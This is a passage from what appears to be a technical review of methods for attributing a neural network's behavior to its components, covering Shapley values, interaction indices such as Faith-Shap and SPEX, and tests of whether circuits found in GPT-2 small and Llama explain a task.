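A Shapley value requires v(S) for every set S, so it depends on all the choices of replacement values and prompts that affect other ablation results. It also gives a lot of weight to badly damaged networks, which never occur in normal use. In a random order, a head is equally likely to be switched on at any position. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, about 90 percent of the weight therefore goes to comparisons in which more than a tenth of the other heads are ablated.

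Kumar and colleagues describe the corresponding problem for inputs. Suppose researchers train a model on three features, one of which is always the product of the other two. To calculate Shapley values, they replace some features and keep others, which creates combinations that can't occur. The model's output for these combinations is little evidence of what it learned, but it affects each feature's share of the credit. Kumar and colleagues also cite researchers who built models that discriminate on realistic data but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs that SHAP creates, so SHAP's explanations made the models look fair.

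The alternative for inputs is to average only over realistic cases that match the known features. But then a feature the model ignores can get credit because it is correlated with one the model uses. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* gives the example of a model that outputs y² and ignores x. If x = 5 occurs only when y = 5, x and y each get half the credit. Similarly, a simple model of diabetes ignored seven of its ten features, but all seven got nonzero scores. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two approaches a catch-22.

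Only half of this dilemma applies to components. Researchers ablate them directly, so if nothing in the network uses a component's output, that component gets zero credit, even if it closely tracks another component. But ablation still puts the network in unrealistic states.

Several critics of SHAP now blame the value function and not Shapley's rule. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, discuss a model with two features that are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is −0.5 when x₂ = 0 and 1.5 when x₂ = 1. For an input where both features are 1, SHAP's value function is the average output when we know only the features in S:

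| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Only x₁ | 1 |
| Only x₂ | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Learning x₁ first raises the average output by 0.25, and learning it second lowers the average by 0.25, so x₁ has a Shapley value of zero. Learning x₂ adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so x₂ has a value of 0.25. Yet x₁ = 1 guarantees the output whatever x₂ is.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argued from such cases that Shapley values for explaining models are "fundamentally flawed", and suggested that the calculation counts some sets of features it should leave out. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) instead keep the Shapley value and change the game it is applied to. In the version that Létoffé and colleagues describe, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example,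 this gives x₁ a value of 1 and x₂ a value of 0.

The two value functions measure different things. SHAP's scores correctly add up to the 0.25 by which the output exceeds its average, but they don't show which feature guarantees the output. The new scores do show this, but they don't reflect how much the output changes. Létoffé and colleagues scored the similarity of the two feature rankings from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. Approximation errors may explain some of the difference, but the same rule can give very different results with different value functions.

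Changing the value function therefore moves the problem to the choice of v, where the uniqueness theorem can't help because it applies only after v is chosen. This particular change also wouldn't help much with components. Fixing more features can never undo a guarantee, but switching on a component can make a score worse, as Ghorbani and Zou's two neurons do.

For components, studying fewer players is more promising. When we divided credit between the name movers and their backups, we ablated at most 11 of the 144 heads at once. The shares then apply only to the effect of those heads, but the model stays much closer to its normal state.

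### Whether the axioms hold for causes

Shapley's conditions are easy to defend when people have earned money together. All of the money has to go to somebody, so the shares should add up to the total. It is less clear why the effects of causes should add up to a total, since an effect such as a plant's height doesn't have to be shared out. In Northcott's example, a corn plant's genes and its environment each made a difference of 145 cm relative to having none, and so did the two together. The separate effects therefore add up to twice the joint effect.

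In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) examine the axioms for a similar problem, scoring how responsible each fact in a database is for the answer to a yes-or-no query. They find only two of the four clearly desirable: interchangeable facts should get equal scores, and irrelevant facts should get zero. They question the fixed total, because adding a relevant fact then changes the scores of all the others. They consider additivity "nonsensical" for yes-or-no queries, since the sum of two such queries isn't another one.

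Additivity makes more sense for a logit difference, because we can average it over prompts and expect the shares to average too. But the uniqueness proof also requires breaking a single behavior into imaginary pieces and assuming that we may divide the credit for each one separately. For example, when either of two heads suffices for the behavior, one piece has size −1 and requires both heads. No experiment measures these pieces individually. Kumar and colleagues cite a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms.

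Without additivity, we could give nothing to irrelevant components and divide the total equally among the rest. If the effects add, and one head contributes 0.9 and another 0.1, this rule would give them half each. Additivity prevents that, but the Shapley value can be just as crude when effects multiply. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, they all get equal shares, even if one is far larger than the others.

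Many more rules are possible if credits need not sum to a fixed total. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes that every weighted average of a player's added effects satisfies additivity and gives irrelevant players zero. This family includes the amount a component recovers alone, which puts all the weight on the background where everything else is ablated, and the amount lost by ablating it, which puts all the weight on the intact background. So the Shapley value differs from these simpler measures mainly in keeping the total fixed.

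The best-known alternative is the Banzhaf value, which gives every background equal weight. When a behavior needs both A and B, A gets ½, as before. If we divide B into two required parts, A matters in only one of four backgrounds and gets ¼, and the three values add up to 75 percent. If either part of B is enough, A gets ¾ and the total is 125 percent. In this example, the Banzhaf value depends even more than the Shapley value on how we divide the network. It also puts more weight on unrealistic states, because for a head in GPT-2 small, about 95 percent of the backgrounds have between 60 and 83 of the other 143 heads ablated.

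The advantage of the Banzhaf value is its clear causal meaning. Bienvenu and colleagues note that, for yes-or-no queries, it equals a measure called the causal effect. This is the average difference that switching on one component makes when a separate coin toss decides whether each of the others is on.

Bienvenu and colleagues prefer to score each fact by the number and size of the minimal sufficient sets it belongs to, meaning sufficient sets from which nothing can be removed. When a behavior needs A and either B₁ or B₂, these sets are {A, B₁} and {A, B₂}. A belongs to both, while B₁ and B₂ belong to one each, so A gets twice the score of B₁. The Shapley value gives A four times the score of B₁. They prove that each of their measures is itself the Shapley value of some other game, which again shows how much the scores depend on the choice of game. But they assume that adding a fact never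 makes a true answer false. The corresponding assumption for components fails when attention heads push against the right answer.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar scores. Two such methods may agree only because they share assumptions, so their agreement doesn't establish that they divide credit correctly.

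### Respecting the order of computation

Another reply is that the rule should respect causal order. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) drops the requirement that interchangeable players get equal shares and averages only over orders that fit what we know about the causes. Putting known causes before their effects is meant to favor root causes, while putting them after their effects favors immediate causes.

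The choice can matter a lot. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. With ordinary Shapley values, sex accounted for a fairly small share of the model's accuracy. When they put age, sex, native country and race before features such as marital status and occupation, sex got the largest share, about 3 percentage points of accuracy, because it now got credit for the information it gives about the later features.

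This approach gives odd results with ablations, even though it seems well suited to a transformer, which has a known order of computation. In the idealized model, an induction head needs a mark left by an earlier previous-token head. If we switch on the previous-token head first, nothing happens until we switch on the induction head, so the induction head gets 100 percent of the credit. The previous-token head gets none, although this order was meant to favor root causes. If we switch on the induction head first, the previous-token head gets 100 percent.

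Frye and colleagues used a value function based on correlations, in which knowing a cause already tells us something about its effects. Switching on a head while its successor is ablated has no such benefit. In any case, heads compute their outputs in a certain order, but nobody switches them on in that order, since all of them are working in a normal run.

*Why did the distribution change?* (2021), which divides a change in data among causal mechanisms, recommends the ordinary Shapley value because averaging over all orders avoids having to choose one arbitrarily. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) also keeps all four axioms. It puts the causal information into the value function by setting features through intervention instead of only observing them. Ablation tables already use similar interventions. Averaging over all orders is sensible if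 we have no reason to prefer any of them, but that justifies treating the components evenly without giving us evidence that the network itself divides the credit that way.

### Whether this answers Lewontin

Lewontin said that when causes interact, nobody can say how much of an outcome each one caused. The Shapley value nonetheless assigns each cause an amount, and the amounts always add up to the total effect. In Northcott's greenhouse example, a new strain and a new greenhouse would each raise the yield on its own, but together they lower it from 4 to 2. The Shapley value gives the strain 0 and the greenhouse −2. A farmer who relied on these figures would see no reason to buy either, although the new strain alone would double the yield.

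There is also a more direct connection to his argument. Choose a probability p at random between 0 and 1, and let each of the other components work with probability p. The average effect of switching on component i is then exactly its Shapley value, because

∫ pˢ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ dp = s! (n − 1 − s)! / n!,

where p runs from 0 to 1 and s is the number of other components that are working. The right-hand side is the weight that the Shapley formula gives to a set of that size.

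So a Shapley value is a main effect, as in the analysis of variance, in an imaginary population of damaged networks. Lewontin objected that a main effect depends on the population. Shapley's rule fixes the population, so two researchers who use the same table will get the same shares. This improves on shares that depend on which environments a geneticist happened to sample. But nobody uses a language model with a random selection of its heads ablated, so we have no particular reason to care about this population more than another.

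The choice of population matters only when the effects interact. In that case, Lewontin said there was no fact about how to divide the credit, and the Shapley value divides it by convention. Shapley values may still be a good way to choose which heads to study if researchers can study only ten in detail.

If one man mixes the mortar for Lewontin's wall and another lays the bricks, the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. If a third man takes over carrying the mortar, each gets a third. The bricklayer's share falls, although his work hasn't changed. These shares might be a fair way to divide the men's pay, but they don't measure how much of the wall each man built.

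## Reporting interactions instead of single shares

Researchers who have measured several combinations of components have already measured how those components act together. They can report these joint effects directly instead of compressing the results into one share per component.

The uniqueness proof for Shapley values supplies the method. It breaks any table of v(S) into all-or-nothing behaviors, each of which appears only when every component in some set works. The amount that belongs to a set S is its Möbius term, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, define as

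a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself. Adding the terms back up gives the original table exactly:

v(S) = Σ a(R),

where R runs over the subsets of S. For three components, with AB short for the set of A and B, the terms are

a(A) = v(A) − v(∅)

a(AB) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

a(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(∅),

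and likewise for the other single components and pairs. The first is the amount A recovers alone. The second is the interaction between A and B while C is ablated, and the third is the change in that interaction when C comes on.

In an invented example, the scores and terms are:

| Components working normally | Score | Möbius term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
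| A and B | 4 | 3 |
| A and C | 2 | −1 |
| B and C | 2 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 1 |

The Shapley value divides each term equally among its members. A gets 1 + 3/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 2.33, B gets 0 + 3/2 + 0 + 1/3 = 1.83, and C gets 2 − 1/2 + 0 + 1/3 = 1.83.

So B and C have equal shares, although they behave very differently. B recovers nothing alone, but ablating it lowers the full score from 6 to 2. C recovers 2 alone, and ablating it lowers the score only from 6 to 4. The terms show that most of B's credit comes from its interaction with A, while most of C's comes from what it recovers alone.

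These terms start from a network in which all three components are ablated. Gong and colleagues instead start from the intact model and expand the losses, which makes the single terms in the example 4, 4 and 2 rather than 1, 0 and 2. The two expansions contain the same information, but a reader needs to know which one a paper uses.

### Stopping at pairs

The number of terms doubles with every extra component. With 96 attention heads, there are 4,560 pairs but about 8 × 10²⁸ terms altogether. An interaction index reports terms only up to a chosen size, such as pairs, so it needs a rule for where to count the joint effects of larger groups.

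The Shapley-Taylor index leaves all terms below the chosen size unchanged. It divides each larger term equally among the sets of the chosen size that it contains, so each of the three pairs gets a third of the three-way term above. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) defines the index as an average over random orders of the components. When the chosen size is one, the index is the ordinary Shapley value.

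Faith-Shap also reduces to the Shapley value in that case, but it treats the list as a prediction. It chooses the single and pair terms whose sums come closest to v(S) across all sets, by weighted least squares, while matching v(∅) and v(N) exactly. For the example, the two indices give:

| Term | Full list | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
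| C | 2 | 2 | 1.83 |
| A and B | 3 | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| A and C | −1 | −0.67 | −0.5 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 1 | | |

Each column adds up to 6. Shapley-Taylor reproduces the score of each component alone but overestimates the score of every pair by 0.33. Faith-Shap is off by 0.17 for each component alone and for every pair.

Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor can even disagree about whether components help or hinder one another. Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people working on a task that needs at least two of them. A group produces one unit per member, minus 0.1 for every pair in it, because some pairs don't cooperate. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, since nobody produces anything alone, and divides the full group's output of 5.5 among the 55 pairs. Each pair therefore gets +0.1, as if people worked better together.

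Both indices satisfy natural extensions of Shapley's four axioms, but these extensions no longer determine a single rule once interactions get their own shares. Shapley-Taylor is better for describing what a component does with everything else ablated, and Faith-Shap is better for predicting the results of many different ablations. However, which index predicts best depends on how much weight each set of components gets. If all sets count equally and the shares don't have to add up to the total, the procedure behind Faith-Shap gives a different index, Faith-Banzhaf.

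Measuring only pairwise interactions may lose little in practice. When Gong and colleagues ranked possible backups using only their pairwise interactions with the name movers, the ROC-AUC was 0.927, compared with 0.941 when they included interactions of every size.

### Finding the large terms without testing every set

Methods such as Faith-Shap have to consider every interaction up to the chosen size. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) instead assume that most terms are close to zero and search for the few that aren't. They designed the method for a model's inputs. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately give positive credit to "never" and to "fails", while SPEX identifies the double negative.

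SPEX doesn't look for Möbius terms directly, because they amplify measurement errors. A term for ten components adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, so if the scores have independent errors of equal size, the error in the term is 32 times as large. SPEX uses Fourier terms, which average over the whole table:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S).

The sum runs over all sets S, adding the score of S if it contains an even number of T's members and subtracting the score if the number is odd. The two kinds of term carry the same information, and formulas exist for converting one into the other.

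SPEX finds the large Fourier terms using ideas from error-correcting codes, which recover messages sent over noisy channels. A mask is a choice of which inputs or components to remove. Each batch of masks yields sums of many Fourier terms. If just one term in a sum is large, shifting the masks systematically flips its sign in a pattern that reveals which inputs or components it contains. With 100 inputs, there are about 79 million sets of up to five, but SPEX needs only around 20,000 runs of the model.

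That is still a lot for a large model. ProxySPEX, which Butler and colleagues developed from SPEX, needs about a tenth as many runs. It removes a random selection of inputs or components on each run, records the model's output, and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. Each tree branches on a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether head 5 was kept and then whether head 9 was, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The prediction at the end of a branch depends on several components at once, so trees can represent interactions. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier terms exactly, without running the model again, and keeps the largest. On two tasks with words or image patches as inputs, about 200 terms predicted the output as accurately as a much longer list did.

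Trees work well here because when a set of inputs has a large Fourier term, its subsets tend to have large terms too. In those two tasks, if a set had one of the largest terms, on average more than 80 percent of the sets obtained by dropping one member did too. Two heads that a model needs together fit this pattern, because each head's own term is as large as the joint one. Ghorbani and Zou's two neurons, which help only if both are present or both absent, don't fit it, because their single terms are zero. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that trees do badly when sets have large terms but their subsets don't.

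### Attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B as it answered multiple-choice questions on high-school US history from the MMLU benchmark. They studied three groups of three layers, with 96 heads in each group, and left the rest of the model intact. For each group, they set the outputs of a random selection of heads to zero, measured accuracy on 120 questions, and repeated this for 5,000 selections. At 1.7 seconds per selection, each group took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

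They then fitted both ProxySPEX and a purely additive model, a linear regression that drops weak effects. Each model chose which heads to keep when only 50, 66 or 83 percent could stay. A third method simply took the best of 5,000 random selections of the required size. On the 111 remaining questions, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave the highest accuracy in all nine comparisons:

| Layers | Gain, 50% kept | Gain, 66% kept | Gain, 83% kept | Energy: single heads | Energy: within a layer | Energy: across layers |
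|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 11% | 2% | 4% | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 6% | 1% | 5% | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 1% | 3% | 3% | 51% | 39% | 10% |

The paper doesn't specify whether the gains are over the additive model or the random search. Six of the nine gains are 4 percent or less, at most about four questions, so their consistent direction is better evidence than the size of any one gain. The gains also don't grow with the interactions. The largest is in the early layers, where single-head effects dominate.

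The last three columns divide the "spectral energy", the sum of the squared Fourier terms. Interactions between heads in the same layer account for 8 percent of it in the first three layers and 39 percent in the last three. Heads in the same layer don't receive one another's outputs, so these interactions must arise later, for instance in an MLP block or in the step from logits to a right or wrong answer.

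Part of the within-layer interaction may come from the ablation itself. After setting some heads to zero, Butler and colleagues scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads in that layer to compensate, doubling them if half the heads were missing. The strength of each head's output therefore depended on how many others in its layer remained. They used this scaling in all three groups, so it can't explain the increase by itself, but the last layers could be more sensitive to it.

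### A variance share over random masks

A statement such as "interactions carry 49 percent of the energy" looks like a description of the network, but it is another analysis of variance. If each head works with probability one half, independently of the others, then the variance of the score across all masks is

Var(v) = Σ F(T)²,

where T runs over all sets except the empty one. The single-head energy is the main effects' share of the variance, and the rest is the interactions' share. (Here it is the variance of the fitted trees' predictions, so the percentages leave out whatever the trees failed to capture.)

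Lewontin's objection therefore applies to the interactions too. Suppose a behavior depends on two heads, and each works with probability p. If the behavior requires both heads, the interaction's share of the variance is (1 − p)/(1 + p). If either head is enough, the share is p/(2 − p).

| Chance that each head works | Interaction share, both needed | Interaction share, either suffices |
|---|---|---|
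| 10% | 82% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 5% | 82% |

The network is the same in every row. When most heads work, two heads that the model needs together look almost additive, and two interchangeable heads look almost purely interactive. When few heads work, the reverse is true. When 50 percent of heads work, as in Butler and colleagues' measurements, the shares don't distinguish between the two relationships.

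Butler and colleagues used the same kind of masks for all three groups of layers, so the groups are still comparable in that respect. But they found the rise from 8 to 39 percent in models missing roughly half of the heads in three layers. The rise might be larger, smaller or absent in a model missing only a few heads.

Publishing the terms themselves avoids some of this dependence, because we can use them to calculate the Shapley values or the variance shares for any other p. But the terms must be accurate for the sets that matter. Both SPEX papers measure accuracy as the share of variance that the fitted terms predict across random masks, and terms that accurately predict the behavior of half-ablated models could be inaccurate for nearly intact ones.

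### Response curves

An ablation table has only two levels for each component, working or ablated. A response curve, the closest match in a network to Lewontin's norm of reaction, covers the levels in between by showing how the behavior changes as researchers gradually weaken a component. Comparing it with a second curve, measured with another component ablated, shows whether the two components interact.

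Gong and colleagues measured the points for such a pair of curves when they weakened the name movers in steps. The last column subtracts the average cost of ablating one of the eight backups:

| Strength of the name movers | Logit difference, all backups working | Logit difference, one backup ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.583 | 2.536 |
| 75% | 2.502 | 2.440 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 2.365 |
| 25% | 2.398 | 2.308 |
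| 0% | 2.357 | 2.253 |

The gap between the curves more than doubles, whereas additive effects would keep it constant. The first curve also bends. Removing the first quarter of the name movers' strength has an effect of 0.081, while removing the last quarter has an effect of only 0.041. Comparing only the two endpoints would not show this bend.

Curves are more informative than on-off tables, and they let readers look up the condition they care about, but they require more measurements. Testing two groups of heads at five levels each takes 25 measurements, while testing eleven separate heads at five levels each would take almost 49 million.

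### What the longer report costs

Researchers can measure every on-off combination of the components in a small circuit. Gong and colleagues ran nearly 300 ablations of GPT-2 small, on 48 prompts each, in about six seconds on a single GPU. At that speed, the 2,048 combinations of the name movers and backups would take less than a minute. All combinations of the 26 heads in the 2022 circuit would take about two weeks, and all combinations of the model's 144 heads would be too many to measure. Beyond a couple of dozen components, researchers have to group them, limit themselves to pairwise interactions or rely on sparse methods.

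Interaction terms can be harder to interpret than to measure. If any one of three heads is enough for a behavior of size 1, each head has a Möbius term of 1, each pair has −1, and the three together have +1. That last term only corrects for subtracting the overlaps too often, though it looks like cooperation. With eight interchangeable heads, there are 255 terms, all of them 1 or −1, and it is far better to report that any one of the eight is enough. Butler and colleagues also acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than single scores.

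Reporting interactions also means giving up a single summary number. A benchmark that ranks a hundred circuits needs one, and a share recovered or a Shapley value is adequate if everyone uses the same test. But a paper about one circuit has room for a small table of joint effects, and a single number is a poor substitute for them.

### A report on the IOI heads

For the name movers and their backups, such a report needs two small tables and a statement of the conditions. The measurements are those of Gong and colleagues: GPT-2 small, IOI prompts built from one template, and heads ablated by setting their outputs to zero, with the other 133 heads and all the MLP blocks working. The average logit difference was:

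| | 8 backups working | 8 backups ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers working | 2.57 | 2.27 |
| 3 name movers ablated | 2.29 | 1.27 |

If M is 1 when the name movers work and 0 when they don't, and B is the same for the backups, the Möbius terms give the whole table in one line:

logit difference = 1.27 + 1.00 M + 1.02 B − 0.72 MB.

The name movers therefore add 1.00 without the backups and 0.28 with them. A reader who wants to know the effect of ablating the name movers can use the figure for the relevant condition and doesn't have to choose between 77 and 22 percent.

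The second table starts from the intact model and shows where the loss of 1.30 comes from when all eleven heads are ablated:

| Source of the loss | Loss in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The eleven heads' separate losses, added up | 0.67 |
| Interactions among the name movers | −0.02 |
| Interactions among the backups | −0.07 |
| Interactions between the two groups | 0.72 |
| Total | 1.30 |

In this table, a positive interaction means the joint loss is larger than the separate losses, so the heads were compensating for one another. Almost half of the loss (0.63 of the 1.30) belongs to no single head. The 0.72 combines the interactions of 24 pairs (each with one name mover and one backup) and of every larger set that includes both kinds of head. Researchers would need the full table of 2,048 combinations to separate them.

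## Whether a percentage can show that a circuit accounts for a capability

The measurements of the name movers and their backups cover one score on one kind of sentence. Researchers often want to conclude from such numbers that the model has a broader capability, such as keeping track of who did what, and that the circuit they found implements it.

The percentage of performance recovered can't support the first half of this conclusion, because it compares the circuit only with the full model. If both answer 60 percent of questions correctly, the circuit recovers 100 percent of the model's performance, even though that performance is mediocre.

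Good test scores may not establish a capability either. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) discusses when a score measures something like reasoning. The psychologist Denny Borsboom defended the view that the capability must exist inside whoever takes the test, and that differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Someone who applies this view to language models could point to circuits as the capability inside the model. Freiesleben replies that researchers have mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviors, such as addition, while psychologists identify reasoning with a pattern of performance across many tasks. To locate reasoning in a model, researchers would have to show that the same internal structures operate across that whole pattern.

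That leaves a more modest claim, that a circuit with a high enough percentage is what produces the behavior on one task.

### Whether a threshold can be justified

The argument for accepting a high share as evidence is that it would be a strange coincidence if the circuit had nothing to do with the capability. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 copying circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit beat all 100. Removing a circuit reduced the model's accuracy to less than half a percent.

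Scoring higher than random sets of connections is a weak test of a circuit, because a search method chose the circuit for its high score from an enormous number of possible sets.

Critics can also object that no threshold is principled when the parts interact. If a circuit recovers 90 percent of a behavior but ablating it removes only 20 percent, the circuit passes an 80 percent threshold on the first measure and fails it on the second. Nothing in the network makes 80 percent a better threshold than 75, either.

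Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, instead tested circuits for three properties of an ideal circuit. It should outscore the full model on about as many prompts as the full model outscores it. Removing it should leave a model whose scores are unrelated to the full model's. Every connection in it should matter more than one added at random. Two circuits in compiled models, whose workings are known, passed all three tests. Of four circuits from trained transformers, one for continuing repeated sequences passed two tests, one for completing code documentation passed one, and the IOI circuit and one for comparing years passed none.

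These tests are very strict. A circuit that scores 1 percent too low on every prompt fails the first test because it never outscores the model, though most people would call it an excellent match. The tests also still require someone to choose a tolerance.

The critics are right about the middle of the scale. Near 100 percent by both measures, the exact threshold hardly matters.

A compromise is to fix the question, the ablation, the prompts and the threshold before seeing any results, so that no one can choose the threshold to suit the score. Shi and colleagues also offer more lenient tests, in which researchers decide in advance what kind of random circuits to compare with and what fraction of them the circuit must beat. However, two teams could fix different sensible tests and reach opposite conclusions.

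Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often that might happen for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Mahale preregistered 18,480 combinations of settings, all from published software. One of the seven search objectives failed to run, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of those produced a usable circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, about which layers contribute most to the behavior and how widely the contributions are spread. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement, from 41 percent of the circuits, attributed the behavior to early layers, and the next most common, from 28 percent, to late layers.

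Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if a large majority of defensible settings lead to it, with a minimum of 80 percent in the most lenient version.

Some of the disagreement comes from circuits that few researchers would defend. A third of the circuits had just ten connections, and accuracy ranged from 51 percent, hardly better than guessing, to 95 percent, depending on the circuit's size. Among circuits of the same size, statements about the layers alone differed 27 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for random circuits, so the searches did find something. Fixing the test beforehand prevents researchers from adjusting the threshold to suit the result, but passing it doesn't show that a circuit is the only possible answer.

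### Choosing between rival mechanisms

Lewontin's objection to dividing credit between interacting causes doesn't apply when we only want to know which of two alternative causes produced a result. His doctor, for example, wants to know which of two causes is behind a patient's disorder. We can similarly ask whether a model copied an answer from the prompt or recalled it from training.

To build a case where the answer is known, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorized table after another. Six learned both rules and passed a check that the rules depended on different parts of the model. In those six, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall, and ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse.

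The researchers then searched for circuits. Two circuits for the same rule shared 79 percent of the connections that appeared in either one, and each worked on the other's prompts. Circuits for different rules shared 21 percent, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The evidence for two mechanisms is the pattern of which intervention damages which answers, so there is no need to decide whether attention produced 60 percent of a copied word.

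The question has a clear answer only if the mechanisms are alternatives. In an ordinary language model, copying and recall may both raise the logit of the right answer on the same prompt. We can still find out whether either was necessary or sufficient there, but we can't say how much of the answer came from each, just as we can't say how much of Lewontin's wall came from the person who laid the bricks and how much from the one who mixed the mortar.

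### Consistency and specificity

A circuit may have a high percentage because it contains parts that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani examined this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colors, and two sets of science questions.

Components were scored with two methods, EAP-IG, which is based on integrated gradients, and RelP, which passes credit back through the layers while keeping the total constant. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the highest-scoring 10 percent of components formed that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of those circuits.

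*Reuse* is the average fraction of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, so it measures consistency across inputs. The *specificity gap* is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is ablated. The results, with medians for reuse, were:

| | Reuse, EAP-IG | Reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
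|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Losing another task's circuit hurts a task almost as much as losing its own, with a gap of only 0.7 points. The recurrence of the same heads and MLP blocks from prompt to prompt is therefore weak evidence of a stable mechanism for that task. In one Llama model, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the prompt. Such components would recur in a circuit for nearly any task.

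Addition was an exception. Ablating the components in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition, but only 25 percent of the accuracy on the other tasks.

The pattern reverses for single neurons. The circuits are specific, but few neurons recur. Noise among the lowest-ranked neurons may contribute to the low reuse, since a prompt's circuit contains more than 20,000 neurons at this setting. But noise can't fully explain it, because reuse was also far lower for neurons than for components when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 percent. Specificity also doesn't guarantee importance, since ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

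The choice of method also affected which components were in the circuit more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an overlap of 0.23, where 0 means no shared components and 1 means identical circuits. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

This doesn't show that a model has one mechanism for each method, because one method may be worse. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to choose as many connections as their main method did, the resulting circuits recovered 2 to 15 percent of the model's accuracy, except in the smallest model. The main method's circuits recovered 79 to 99 percent.

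Li and Subramani suggest that reusing the same parts for many tasks may help models generalize, so a lack of specificity isn't necessarily a fault in the model. But a set of parts that addition shares with science questions can't be what distinguishes addition.

### Many circuits with the same score

Even a specific circuit may not be the only one that reproduces a behavior. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small networks and found that many different circuits could reproduce a network's behavior without error, and that one circuit could have several valid interpretations. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) ran the same search on GPT-2 small from 12 random starting points. The resulting circuits were about equally faithful, but the overlap between two of them was typically only 0.5 to 0.7.

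Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different circuits by penalizing connections that earlier circuits had used. They found two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on 100 percent of prompts. Removing either circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Either circuit alone therefore recovers about 100 percent of the model's accuracy above guessing, and removing either one loses about 100 percent of it.

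The two circuits can't be independent mechanisms, though. Removing the first leaves 93 percent of the second in place, so the behavior should survive if the second works independently, but it doesn't. Either some of the 96 connections they share are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with what remains of the second circuit.

Across 20 such searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 appeared in all of them. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core, but those 11 connections alone reached over 90 percent accuracy, so they look very much like one. Every connection counts equally toward the overlap, including those that hardly matter, so a small overlap is weak evidence of different mechanisms.

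The researchers reduced the 11 connections to three, which still reached 86.7 percent accuracy. The three run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the value of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Removing all three lowers it by 69 points, although the three individual drops add up to 0.4.

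Head 10.7 is unexpected in this role, because it is one of the copy-suppression heads that normally work against the right answer. In the three-connection circuit, its query and key receive no input, so its attention can't depend on the text and should be spread equally over all the tokens. If it lowers the logit of every name it attends to, it will lower the repeated name's logit twice and the right answer's once, which leaves the right answer ahead. This probably explains the 86.7 percent, though the paper doesn't test it. If so, the high percentage comes from a mechanism that the ablation created, not from how the intact model uses the head.

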